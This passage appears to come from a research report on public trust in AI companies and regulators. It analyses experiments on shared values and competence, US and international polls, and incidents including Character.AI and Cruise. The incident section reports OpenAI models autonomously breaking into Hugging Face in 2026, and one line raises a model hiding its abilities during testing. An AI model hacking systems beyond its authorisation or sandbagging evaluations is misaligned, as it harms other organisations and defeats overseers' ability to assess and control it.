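Controlling for perceived ability removes part of the effect that a shared strategy may have on trust. Students who shared the AI's strategy also thought it more able, although its record was the same in both groups. Similarly, someone who believes that bold investments are wise will think an adviser who recommends them is skilled, and may trust him for that reason. The analysis would attribute this trust to ability, even though it came from agreement. The result also resembles a link proposed by the trust, confidence and cooperation model, in which people judge a record more favorably when they think its owner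 is on their side. The experiment by Twyman and colleagues could not test that link.

Students' choices with real money at stake give less support to shared values. At the end, they faced 15 more investments and chose how many to leave to the AI. They handed over practically the same number whether it shared their strategy (8.96 on average) or not (8.69). The AI's perceived ability did predict how many they handed over, but this too is only a correlation, because the researchers kept the AI's record the same for everyone. Students who felt like delegating may have said afterwards that the AI was able.

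Yokoi and Nakayachi think their students may not have cared much about the strategy because they and the AI had the same goal of earning points, and the size of an investment was just a means to that goal. They note that an earlier study of cars with smart systems found a large effect when the system shared the driver's goals. People might likewise care more about what an AI company is trying to achieve than about its preferred methods. But goals and means are harder to separate outside a game. For example, someone who wants AI to cure diseases may care a great deal about how quickly a company releases its models.

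Moral beliefs also affected trust. In *Trust in Autonomous Cars*, Yokoi and Nakayachi (2020) gave participants versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which one can save several people only by harming someone else. In an experiment with 128 people, participants who favoured the greater good had much more trust in a self-driving car that shared this view. Two further experiments, with 71 and 196 people, found no evidence that sharing a belief against deliberate harm had the same effect.

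A larger experiment suggests that it does. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021), in *Trust in autonomous cars: The role of value similarity and capacity for sympathy*, tested 609 people online and found that both kinds of shared belief increased trust. The earlier experiments may have been too small to detect this. Participants also thought that a self-driving car could not feel sympathy for the potential victims, which lowered their trust in it. So people may still hesitate to trust a car that makes the choice they would have made.

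Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tried to vary a broader set of values. They measured how important 89 participants considered ten basic values, such as security, tradition and pleasure. Five AI agents then advised each participant on how to rescue a hostage. One agent's advice reflected the participant's two most important values, another's reflected the next two, and so on down to the two least important.

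Participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first, which was meant to be the closest match. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore replaced their five categories with participants' own similarity ratings. Participants tended to trust agents more when they rated them as more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.46. But because the manipulation failed, this is no better evidence of cause and effect than a survey. Participants may have rated an agent as similar because they liked its advice.

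Three researchers wrote the agents' advice to express particular values and revised it over several rounds, but readers still got a different impression. An AI company that announces its values to millions of people has even less control over how people interpret those values.

### Warmth, competence and newer AI models

Many researchers who study trust in AI systems ask about warmth instead of shared values. In psychology, warmth means how good a person's or group's intentions seem. It is closer to integrity than to agreement about aims.

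The largest comparison of warmth and competence is *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of 2,187 Chinese adults in autumn 2023. It covered 19 possible influences on trust in AI, including transparency, privacy protection, familiarity and how much AI resembles humans. Warmth and competence had the strongest correlations with trust, at 0.63 and 0.60. Together they accounted for 47% of the differences in trust, and the other 17 added less than 10 percentage points.

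Warmth and competence correlated with each other at 0.58. Combining this with each one's correlation with trust gives standardized regression weights of about 0.42 for warmth and 0.35 for competence. A small difference in how well the questions measured each quality could produce a gap of this size. In the Japanese results for TEPCO, the gap was much larger, with shared values having more than four times the weight of ability.

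Competence raised trust more among people who thought AI was warm. If competence has a weight of 0.35 for someone with an average view of AI's warmth, the survey's interaction implies a weight of about 0.45 for someone one standard deviation above average and 0.25 for someone one standard deviation below. This makes sense if people want to know what a system will do with its abilities. But Hurst and Sintov found no such pattern in their experiment with self-driving cars.

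People who thought that AI protected privacy, was transparent or was accountable also trusted it more. In the survey analysis, perceived warmth explained more of each link than perceived competence did. For example, a user who learns that a chatbot deletes her medical questions may see this more as a sign that it is on her side than as a sign that it is clever.

Newer experiments point more clearly to competence as the stronger influence on trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers varied a language model's apparent warmth and competence across three levels each. Trust rose with each increase in competence. Warmth mainly made the model seem more human and made users feel closer to it.

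Warmth and competence also made users see the model as more similar to themselves. Perceived similarity was 1.03 points higher at the highest level of warmth than at the lowest, and the same comparison for competence gave a difference of 0.77 points. When similarity predicts trust in a survey, competence may therefore explain part of the link. The investment game suggested that agreement can also affect perceived ability.

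How much competence matters may also depend on the stakes. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026) distinguished trust based on competence, reliability and professionalism from emotional trust. Trust based on competence was the best predictor of whether people followed an AI's advice at both low and high risk, while emotional trust predicted it only at low risk. Supportive language increased emotional trust, so a friendly tone might make people more likely to follow low-risk advice, such as trying a recipe, but not high-risk advice, such as changing their medication.

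This can be reconciled with the idea that people rely on values when an issue matters to them, because emotional trust is not a judgement about values. A chatbot can comfort a user without giving her any idea of what its developer wants. Su also studied whether people follow advice, which is a form of acceptance. People may follow a competent adviser even if they dislike the adviser's employer.

### What carries over from systems to companies

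If competence counts for more when people can see a record of it, these experiments probably exaggerate its importance for trust in AI companies. A user can check much of an AI system's work, but outsiders can't see whether a company would notice a model that was hiding its abilities during a test.

People can also ignore an AI's advice. The students in Kyoto could overrule their investment adviser in every round, and nobody else suffered if they chose badly. The public has no such choice about an AI company's riskiest experiments. The adviser gained nothing when students lost, so the students had less reason to question its motives than the public has to question a company's.

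None of these experiments separated skill at building AI from skill at controlling it, because they used chatbots that give advice, a task that does not require keeping anything under control.

People can see an adviser as more able when it agrees with them, and as more similar to them when it is able. This finding is safer to apply to companies, because the same probably happens when people judge them.

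Opinions of AI systems may also affect opinions of companies more directly. In the 2023 US survey, trust in AI technologies correlated at 0.67 with trust in AI companies. People who find a chatbot reliable may credit its developer, but people who already admire the developer may also be more likely to trust its chatbot. Nobody has followed the same people for long enough to show which happens more.

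### Does trust make people less worried?

According to the causal chain account, trust reduces perceived risk. In the US survey, people with more trust in AI companies tended to see less danger in AI, with a correlation of −0.39, which fits this account. But part of the correlation comes from overlap between the questions, because saying that an AI's creators can control all its future versions is close to saying that AI isn't dangerous.

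A much larger survey from China found a different pattern. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) uses face-to-face interviews with 10,294 adults in 31 provinces from October 2024 to February 2025. The main analysis covers the 6,617 who gave definite answers to the key questions. The study is about trust in automated technology in general, not in companies or regulators. The researchers measured people's general readiness to trust such technology and how far they believed it to be competent, benevolent and honest or principled.

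The table shows how each of these was related to the benefits and risks that people saw in AI, with the others held constant.

| Form of trust | Perceived benefits | Perceived risks |
|---|---|---|
| General readiness to trust | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Competence | 0.13 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Benevolence | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| Integrity | 0.16 | −0.02 (not significant) |

Every form of trust was associated with greater perceived benefits, but only belief in benevolence was associated with smaller perceived risks. People who were readier to trust automated technology saw slightly greater risks. *Beyond Risk Reduction* calls this combination "vigilant trust" and suggests that people who are open to a technology pay more attention to information about it, and so learn about its dangers as well as its uses. Consistent with this explanation, people who knew more about AI saw both greater benefits and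 greater risks.

Vigilant trust differs slightly from critical trust. A vigilant truster may have no doubts about the institution she relies on, but she still checks the technology because she knows it can go wrong.

The link between readiness to trust and perceived risk is weak and may reflect how people answer questionnaires. The risk questions used an agreement scale, so if some respondents agree with most statements, they will agree both that they trust technology and that AI threatens jobs and privacy. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the sample, many of whom had probably never thought much about AI. The result for benevolence is harder to explain this way, since a habit of agreeing would have pushed it in the opposite direction.

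People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more willing to accept it, with a weight of 0.06, compared with 0.30 for perceived benefits. For the least-known products alone, perceived risk had no significant effect on acceptance. The researchers suggest that Chinese respondents may feel able to use AI despite its risks because they expect the government to keep it safe. If so, people who see the same risks could reject AI in a country where they don't expect that protection.

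The causal chain account is therefore only partly right for these respondents. Trust went with acceptance mainly because trusting people saw greater benefits. Trust generally did not make them feel safer, except for a belief about intentions. In separate analyses of the best-known and least-known AI products, people who thought automated technology was more competent even saw greater risks. We would expect this if they were thinking about how much a capable system can do rather than how well anyone can control it.

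## What AI incidents have done to trust in AI companies

Americans' trust in AI companies was low before the best-known incidents of 2026, and polls show no sudden collapse. Trust rose slightly until 2025 and then slipped, and most of the evidence for the slip predates the break-in at Hugging Face. Among young adults, however, trust fell steeply within a year. The effect of any particular incident is much harder to determine.

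### Low from the start

Most Americans already doubted AI companies' motives in the 2023 Sentience Institute survey. ChatGPT was less than a year old then, so few people could have based their doubts on a record of incidents.

Gallup asks every year whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who trusted them "a lot" or "some" rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. The question covers businesses that use AI, such as a bank that screens loans with it, as well as those that build it, so it is only a rough guide to trust in developers.

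Each month, the polling company Morning Consult asks Americans whether they trust specific AI brands to do the right thing. It calculates net trust by subtracting the share who distrust a brand from the share who trust it. According to *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), average net trust across ten brands, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini, rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

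Americans' feelings about AI itself were worsening before the break-in. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Pew conducted the latest survey from 22 to 28 June 2026 (*Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI*, Pew Research Center, 2026), so the break-in did not affect the answers.

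| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 (Gallup) | 30% (2025) | 20% (2026) |
| Average net trust in ten AI brands (Laughlin) | 12.1 (October 2025) | 8.5 (April 2026) |
| Do not trust AI at all (Laughlin) | 27% (August 2025) | 36% (May 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Tangermann) | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |

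Comparing trust across differently worded questions can be misleading. In spring 2026 the average AI brand had positive net trust, but when Morning Consult asked in May whether people trusted "AI companies" to use AI responsibly, net trust was −14. Nothing happened in between that could explain the gap. The second question named no brand and mentioned responsibility, and people apparently think better of individual brands such as Gemini than of the industry.

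The same May survey offers some support for the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back to decades of scepticism towards big institutions (The News International, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*, 2026). Americans trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly more than they trusted news organisations (−22) or the federal government (−28), but less than they trusted banks (−7) or hospitals (−1), so a general dislike of institutions can't be the whole explanation.

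Trust in businesses fell sharply among adults under 30 in Gallup's survey. The share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. The share with little trust barely changed (roughly 41% and 39%). The simplest explanation is that many young people moved down one step, some from little trust to none and others from some trust to little. A poll that offers only "trust" and "don't trust" would miss the move from little trust to none. It would also underestimate the damage an incident does to a company that most people already distrust.

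The Morning Consult series stops in April 2026, and Gallup's article does not give the month of its interviews, so both could have missed a sharp fall after July. Later polls show that opinion was poor in the autumn, but not how much it had changed. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports in October that three in five Britons were not fans of AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that Britons thought far worse of tobacco and gambling firms than of AI companies. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026).

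### Three in four young adults

In August 2026, after the break-in, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab polled 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, according to Denver7's *Democratic socialism is growing in popularity among young Americans*. The pollsters named nine technology leaders and asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). More than three in four respondents did not trust Amodei, and 69% did not trust OpenAI's Sam Altman.

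TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* shows Altman in second place with 31%, even though the break-in happened at OpenAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella came first with 35%, Amodei had 24%, and Palantir's Alex Karp came last with 19%.

The question's format probably explains much of this. Wherever Wilkins and TechSpot report both trust and distrust for a leader, the two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no share for people who don't know. Yet most Americans had no opinion of Anthropic a few months earlier. The table compares Morning Consult's March and April figures for the two companies, from all adults, with the August figures for their chief executives.

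| Answer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the company | 17% | 32% |
| Distrust the company | 9% | 23% |
| No opinion of the company | 73% | 44% |
| Trust its chief executive (ages 18 to 34) | 24% | 31% |
| Do not trust its chief executive (ages 18 to 34) | 76% | 69% |

Among people who had an opinion, 65% trusted Anthropic and 58% trusted OpenAI. Amodei's lower score in August may therefore be mainly because fewer people had heard of him. Someone who has never heard of him has no reason to say they trust him, so they choose "don't trust" without judging Anthropic's values or competence.

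The comparison is imperfect, because the two polls asked different age groups about different things. A chief executive may also be less popular than the company. In Morning Consult's May survey, only 12% of adults agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy. But only 28% agreed that people who are not trustworthy run these companies, so most endorsed neither statement. Three in four respondents to the August poll said they distrusted Anthropic's chief executive, but many of them probably lacked trust in him without actively distrusting him.

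### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's first account of its models' break-in at Hugging Face focused on the models' abilities. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI expected such attacks "to become more commonplace" as more AI models gained hacking skills. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), but he did not describe it as malicious either. TechSpot reports that soon after the break-in became public, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its new model, Astra, because of the model's "critical" hacking abilities.

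Until September, a reader could take the break-in for a competence failure at a company that was being open about it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, warning signs had appeared two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI acknowledged it should have responded faster to some early signs. OpenAI was still admitting to poor performance, but a slow response can also look like a lack of care. In November, California's lawsuit alleged bad faith outright by accusing OpenAI of misleading the public.

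The young adults who rated Altman in August had heard about an unprecedented accident but did not yet know about the lawsuit. If integrity violations damage trust more than competence failures do, their answers would understate the eventual harm to OpenAI.

A September survey came closer to the subject of the break-in. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. We would expect the break-in to increase this worry, but we can't tell whether it did without an earlier answer to the same question. People had already been hearing for years, from films as well as scientists, that AI might turn on its makers.

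### The deaths of minors who used Character.AI

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Other families later filed similar lawsuits. The company expressed sympathy and added safety measures, and in late 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

The lawsuits over these deaths accused the company of bad faith. They alleged that it had designed its characters to keep children attached to them, and had released the characters despite knowing the risk. The deaths could also be seen as a failure of competence, because the company may not have known how to make a chatbot reliably recognise when a child is in danger and respond well.

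The ban on minors can support either view. To a sympathetic parent, it may show that the company learned from its mistakes. Another parent may ask why the company did not act sooner, since no scientific breakthrough is needed to stop offering a product to children. OpenAI can say that containing a capable model is hard, but it is more difficult for a company to claim it was unable to act when the remedy it eventually chose was available all along.

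The effect on public trust is hard to see. Morning Consult found that net trust in Character.AI fell by 2.5 points between April 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI lost 2.2 points and the AI search service Perplexity lost 5.4, so Character.AI's drop was not unusually large. It could also be due to chance. Morning Consult interviews between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. If these were simple random samples, the margin of error on Character.AI's yearly change would be about 2.3 points with the largest sample and more than 6 points with the smallest.

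The comparison also starts too late, in April 2025, six months after the first lawsuit. Anyone who had lost trust in the company by then would lower both figures. In spring 2026, 64% of Americans still had no opinion of Character.AI, so even a severe loss of trust among those who followed the lawsuits would hardly change a national average.

Some people may have blamed chatbots in general rather than Character.AI. In the May survey, 31% agreed that people were developing unhealthy relationships with AI companies' products, while 16% agreed that the products could help people who are lonely. If a mother read about the lawsuits and then took a different chatbot away from her son, a survey question about Character.AI would not detect her strong reaction.

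### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The dragging was a competence failure, because the software did not recognise where she was. The company's honesty came into question three weeks later, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and said the company had not shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the full video for officials, sometimes over a bad internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging. The firm did not find that they had set out to deceive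 anyone, but it criticised poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Of the three cases, this one shows most clearly how an accident can turn into an integrity violation. Cruise had a fairly good excuse for the first impact, since a human driver had caused the situation, but no comparable excuse for leaving the worst part out of its account. An employee who lets a video play and says nothing may not consider this lying, but an official who later learns what she missed is likely to feel deceived.

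The regulator's response is the clearest evidence of lost trust here. It let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the collision, then suspended the permits once it knew about the dragging and the missing footage. But the case does not prove that dishonesty did more damage than the accident. The regulator gave two reasons for the suspension, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, and the first would have applied even if Cruise had shown everything. A poll could not easily have separated the public's reactions either, because many people would have learned about the dragging and the omission from the same news report.

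### Jobs, data centres and politics

People who lose trust in an AI company after an incident have usually heard other bad news about AI in the same months, such as news of job losses. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 3% said they had lost a job because of AI and another 24% knew someone who had. Gallup found that the share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. A graduate who can't find work may say she distrusts OpenAI without having heard of Hugging Face.

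Data centres are another source of anger. The News International reports that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $156 billion in all of 2025. In the last week of August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a lawsuit over the effects of social media on young people. People who had read about the settlement might have been thinking of Facebook when they answered questions about AI companies.

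Politics also matters, though polls differ on how. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By May 2026, the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). Morning Consult's average also fell mainly among Democrats, from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans stayed near 18. But in Gallup's survey, trust fell most among Republicans, from 41% to 35%. Republicans may feel differently about AI companies than about businesses that use AI. With elections approaching in November, voters of both parties were also hearing arguments about AI unrelated to any particular incident.

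A comparison between countries also suggests that incidents are only part of the explanation. In the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell in the United States, Canada and Australia but rose in every other market for which Laughlin reports a change, including by 11 points in Indonesia and 4.6 in Britain. People in all these countries use much the same product, so the American decline probably has more to do with how people hear about AI and what they fear from it than with faults in the chatbot.

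### Isolating the effect of one incident

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of Americans, one in February and March and one in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. Opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose from 49% to 61%, but the share who expected AI to harm the country did not change significantly. Opposition to data centres can therefore grow quickly without changing people's overall view of AI. Surveying the same people twice reduced the margin of error on the change in opposition from about 5 points to 3.5.

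The survey had no question about trust in companies, and it ended on 19 July, just before the break-in made the news. But its schedule would suit a study of how an incident affects trust. Annenberg interviewed one half of the second sample by 28 June and the other half from 7 July. If people are randomly assigned to the halves and an incident becomes public between the two dates, a difference in trust between the halves shows the effect of the incident and of anything else that happened in those few days, which is far less than happens in a year. However, with about 660 people in each half, trust would have to change by about 7 points before researchers could be confident that the difference was not due to chance.

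Researchers could also compare companies. Suppose trust in OpenAI fell by 8 points after the break-in and trust in Google fell by 3. If news about jobs and the elections lowered trust in both companies by 3 points, the break-in caused the other 5 points of OpenAI's drop. But the break-in may have caused Google's drop too, in which case it lowered trust in OpenAI by the full 8 points. The comparison gives the right answer only if distrust does not spread between companies, and whether it does is one of the things we want to find out.

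An experiment avoids this problem. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three articles: one about an incident that engineers at an invented AI company had been unable to prevent, one about an incident at the same company whose managers had hidden the danger, and one on another subject. Everyone would then rate the invented company and several real ones. All the groups would have lived through the same news about jobs, data centres and elections, so only the articles could explain a consistent difference between them. The experiment would isolate the effect of an incident better than a poll, but it would be less realistic, because a single article has less force than months of headlines and a lawsuit.

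### Does distrust spread to the whole industry?

*When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* (Trent, 2026) argues that people treat AI as one category, so they count a failure at one company as evidence against all of them. This is a commentator's argument, not an experimental result. It is plausible for companies that people barely know. Someone with no opinion of Anthropic can judge it by little except her opinion of AI companies in general, which a scandal at OpenAI may well change.

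Polls show that people distinguish between the better-known AI brands. In the year to April 2026, net trust in Gemini rose by 6 points while net trust in Elon Musk's company xAI fell by 5.5. Anthropic ranked 15th in the Axios Harris Poll 100 in May, when AI was among the ten most distrusted of the 198 categories that Morning Consult tracks. But distrust could still spread between companies that people rate differently. For example, if a scandal at one company lowered trust in every company by 2 points, Gemini could still gain overall because people like the product.

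Distrust may also spread within one technology but not beyond it. The Fukushima accident made nuclear power less acceptable even in Switzerland, while Japanese trust in most other kinds of risk managers held steady.

How far distrust spreads may also depend on how people explain the incident. In its reply to California, OpenAI defended itself by saying that its competitors face the same challenge, which makes its failure look normal. But people who accept that defense have a reason to worry about Google and Anthropic too, since those companies are trying to control similar systems. People who instead believe the state's allegation that OpenAI misled the public may think its managers are dishonest but see no new reason to doubt managers at other companies.

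A competence failure might therefore hurt the company responsible less, and its competitors more, than an integrity violation would. But an integrity violation would also hurt competitors if people think all AI companies are under the same pressure to hide bad news. In the May survey, 33% of Americans agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risks, and 31% agreed that they put profit before the public good. People who already believe this of the whole industry may take one company's deception as confirming their suspicions about the rest. A competitor that had similar accidents would also find it hard to present itself as the safe alternative, and TechSpot notes that Anthropic and Meta have had their own recent incidents with AI agents.

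## Trust in those who regulate AI

People who distrust every AI company may still tolerate AI if they believe that someone keeps the companies in check. Large majorities of Americans want such oversight, but few trust the politicians who would have to set it up.

### How a regulator changes what a company's motives mean

A regulator protects the public only if it is competent enough to notice a danger and then acts on it. Whether it acts depends partly on whose interests it favors.

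Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that one AI company would hide a serious danger and a 10% chance that another would. The table uses invented numbers to show how likely she should think a hidden danger is to go unchecked under different regulators.

| Regulator | Notices the danger | Acts if it notices | Unchecked at first company | Unchecked at second company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40% | 10% |
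| Skilled and independent | 90% | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Skilled but close to the industry | 90% | 20% | 33% | 8% |
| Independent but unskilled | 20% | 90% | 33% | 8% |

A skilled and independent regulator reduces the difference between the two companies from 30 points to 6, so the voter has much less reason to care which of them means well. Trust in a regulator can therefore substitute for trust in a company.

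A regulator close to the industry gives her little protection and can leave her more worried than if there were no regulator. She may suspect that the first company befriended its overseers because it has something to hide. If that suspicion raises her estimate from 40% to 50%, the chance of an unchecked danger becomes 0.50 × 0.82 = 41%, slightly above the original 40%. An unskilled regulator protects her just as badly but gives her no new reason to suspect the company.

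### Independent standards

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% oppose it. Only 24% have a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face became public.

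The wording includes a drawback, which makes the result more impressive. But it leaves open who would write the standards, and "independent" could mean independent of the companies, of the White House or of both. A Republican who dislikes federal agencies and a Democrat who dislikes President Trump could both say yes with different bodies in mind.

Support is often lower, and the parties further apart, when a question names the government. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports an AI Policy Institute poll in which 68% of respondents, including 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans, supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

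Republicans sometimes support a federal role, however. The Program for Public Consultation (2026) found that 80% of respondents, including 79% of Republicans, favoured a new federal agency that would monitor AI programs, try to anticipate problems and enforce regulations. A new agency has no record to criticise, so people may imagine one they would like.

### Who should decide

Who people say should be in charge of AI depends heavily on the options they are given. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 28% of registered voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because the poll split government into three options, which together received 61%.

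In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults in June, 49% said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, while only 16% preferred the companies. Support for specific powers was much higher. For example, 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a risky system, and 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

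On the question of who should have the final say, 35% answered "not sure", while the published results for the other two questions show only support or opposition. Among those who chose a side on the final say, 75% chose the government, close to the 80% who would let it block a release. The apparent hesitation to let the government use its power may therefore reflect the "not sure" answers.

Scientists rank highly when surveys include them as an option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should decide how such AI is developed. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, followed by AI companies.

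Trust in such a body might depend on which scientists sit on it. Americans find AI scientists less trustworthy than scientists in general, so a panel of prominent AI researchers could face some of the same distrust. Americans might also object to an international body once it had real power. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May about regulating AI, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans opposed it. People may welcome advice from scientists abroad without wanting foreign governments to help decide what American companies can build.

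Americans have little trust in politicians to handle AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31% of Americans approved of how Trump was dealing with AI in September. When asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from the same month, seems to contradict this, since 42% of registered voters thought the Democrats would do a better job on AI and 29% chose the Republicans. But Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, and many who picked a party probably had little faith in it. Only 22% approved of how Democrats in Congress were doing their job, so at least 20% preferred the Democrats on AI without approving of their work in Congress.

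### Wanting regulation from a government one distrusts

CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities across age groups and education levels are sceptical of government policy on AI. Yet most Americans want more regulation. These views are consistent if people trust AI companies to regulate themselves even less than they trust the government to do it.

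The likely mistakes of a bad regulator also matter. A slow regulator would delay new models, even safe ones, but many people would not mind. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Approving a dangerous model would be much worse, but people would face the same danger without any regulator.

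People may also support rules because they do not want to rely on anybody's goodwill. For example, someone may support a legal duty to publish test results in the hope that journalists, courts and rival companies will use the results even if officials do not. Critical trust, which combines reliance with scepticism, describes this attitude well.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* examines how trust relates to support for regulation in the 2023 US survey. Among people with similar backgrounds and the same trust in companies and AI systems, one standard deviation more trust in government went with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI development and 0.20 more for banning some kinds of advanced AI. More trust in companies went with less support for both.

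Before these adjustments, the score for trust in government was almost unrelated to support for slowing AI down, with a correlation of −0.05. The single question about how much people trust governments had a correlation of −0.28 with that support, so the Americans who most wanted to slow AI down tended to trust governments less than other Americans did.

The relationship changes direction because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust the companies see less need for limits. The score for trust in government correlates at 0.50 with the score for trust in companies, which in turn correlates at −0.41 with support for slowing development. Holding only trust in companies constant therefore gives the government score a weight of

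(−0.05 + 0.50 × 0.41) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.21,

which is close to the published 0.23.

Among people who distrust AI companies, those with more faith in government are more likely to want regulation because they expect it to work. But people who distrust both companies and government may still want regulation more than people who trust both, because those who trust both see few problems to fix.

These results do not show whether trust in a regulator can replace trust in a company. If it can, a company's motives should matter less to people who trust the government. The published models estimate one average effect for each kind of trust, so they cannot detect such a difference. Researchers could test for it in the same data by adding an interaction between the two kinds of trust. They would still need to replace support for slowing AI down with a better outcome measure, such as willingness to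 have a company's products in schools or hospitals.

### Judging a regulator's power and its loyalties

The 2023 survey also found that Americans, on average, thought governments were able to regulate AI but did not trust them. On scales from 1 to 7, trust in governments averaged 3.09, while answers averaged 4.79 on whether governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively and 4.84 on whether they have the power to regulate AI development at all. This suggests that the distrust comes at least partly from something other than doubts about governments' power.

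The published figures imply that trust in governments correlated at about 0.32 with the combined answers to the two questions about power, less than half its correlation with trust in AI companies. People's trust in governments may therefore reflect their general attitude toward big institutions more than their view of what governments can do.

A government can have the legal power to stop an AI model but employ nobody who knows how to test one. Some respondents who distrusted governments may have doubted that governments had this expertise, but the survey did not measure this.

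Belief in the government's power seems important for wanting regulation. Replacing the three-question score with the single question about trust reduced the measure's weight in predicting support for slowing AI development from 0.23 to 0.09. This may be because people support rules they think somebody can enforce, whether or not they like the enforcer.

*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, comes closer to measuring shared values. In September, 76% said they put safety ahead of innovation in AI, but only 13% thought Trump did. Even among Republicans, the figures were 73% and 28%. If people trust those who share their priorities, this gap should make them distrust Trump on AI. Consistent with this, 52% of voters disapproved of how he handled it, while 19% approved.

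The Republican answers fit the theory less well. Among Republican voters, 40% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 18% disapproved, so at least 12% approved without thinking he put safety first. Some of them prefer innovation themselves. Others may trust him for reasons unrelated to AI, or may not care enough about it to change their minds about a president they like.

Many Americans also suspect that officials and AI companies are too close. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, asked about a White House dinner for technology leaders including OpenAI's Sam Altman. In its survey, 42% of respondents said such events let companies exert undue influence on policymakers, while 35% saw them as an opportunity for policymakers to hear the industry's concerns. In Verasight's survey, 43% said the rules AI companies had proposed for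 their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they were mainly to protect the public.

A company that helps write its own regulations may gain little trust when those regulations become law. The public could see even a sensible rule as a favour to the company because the company supported it.

### Europe and Asia

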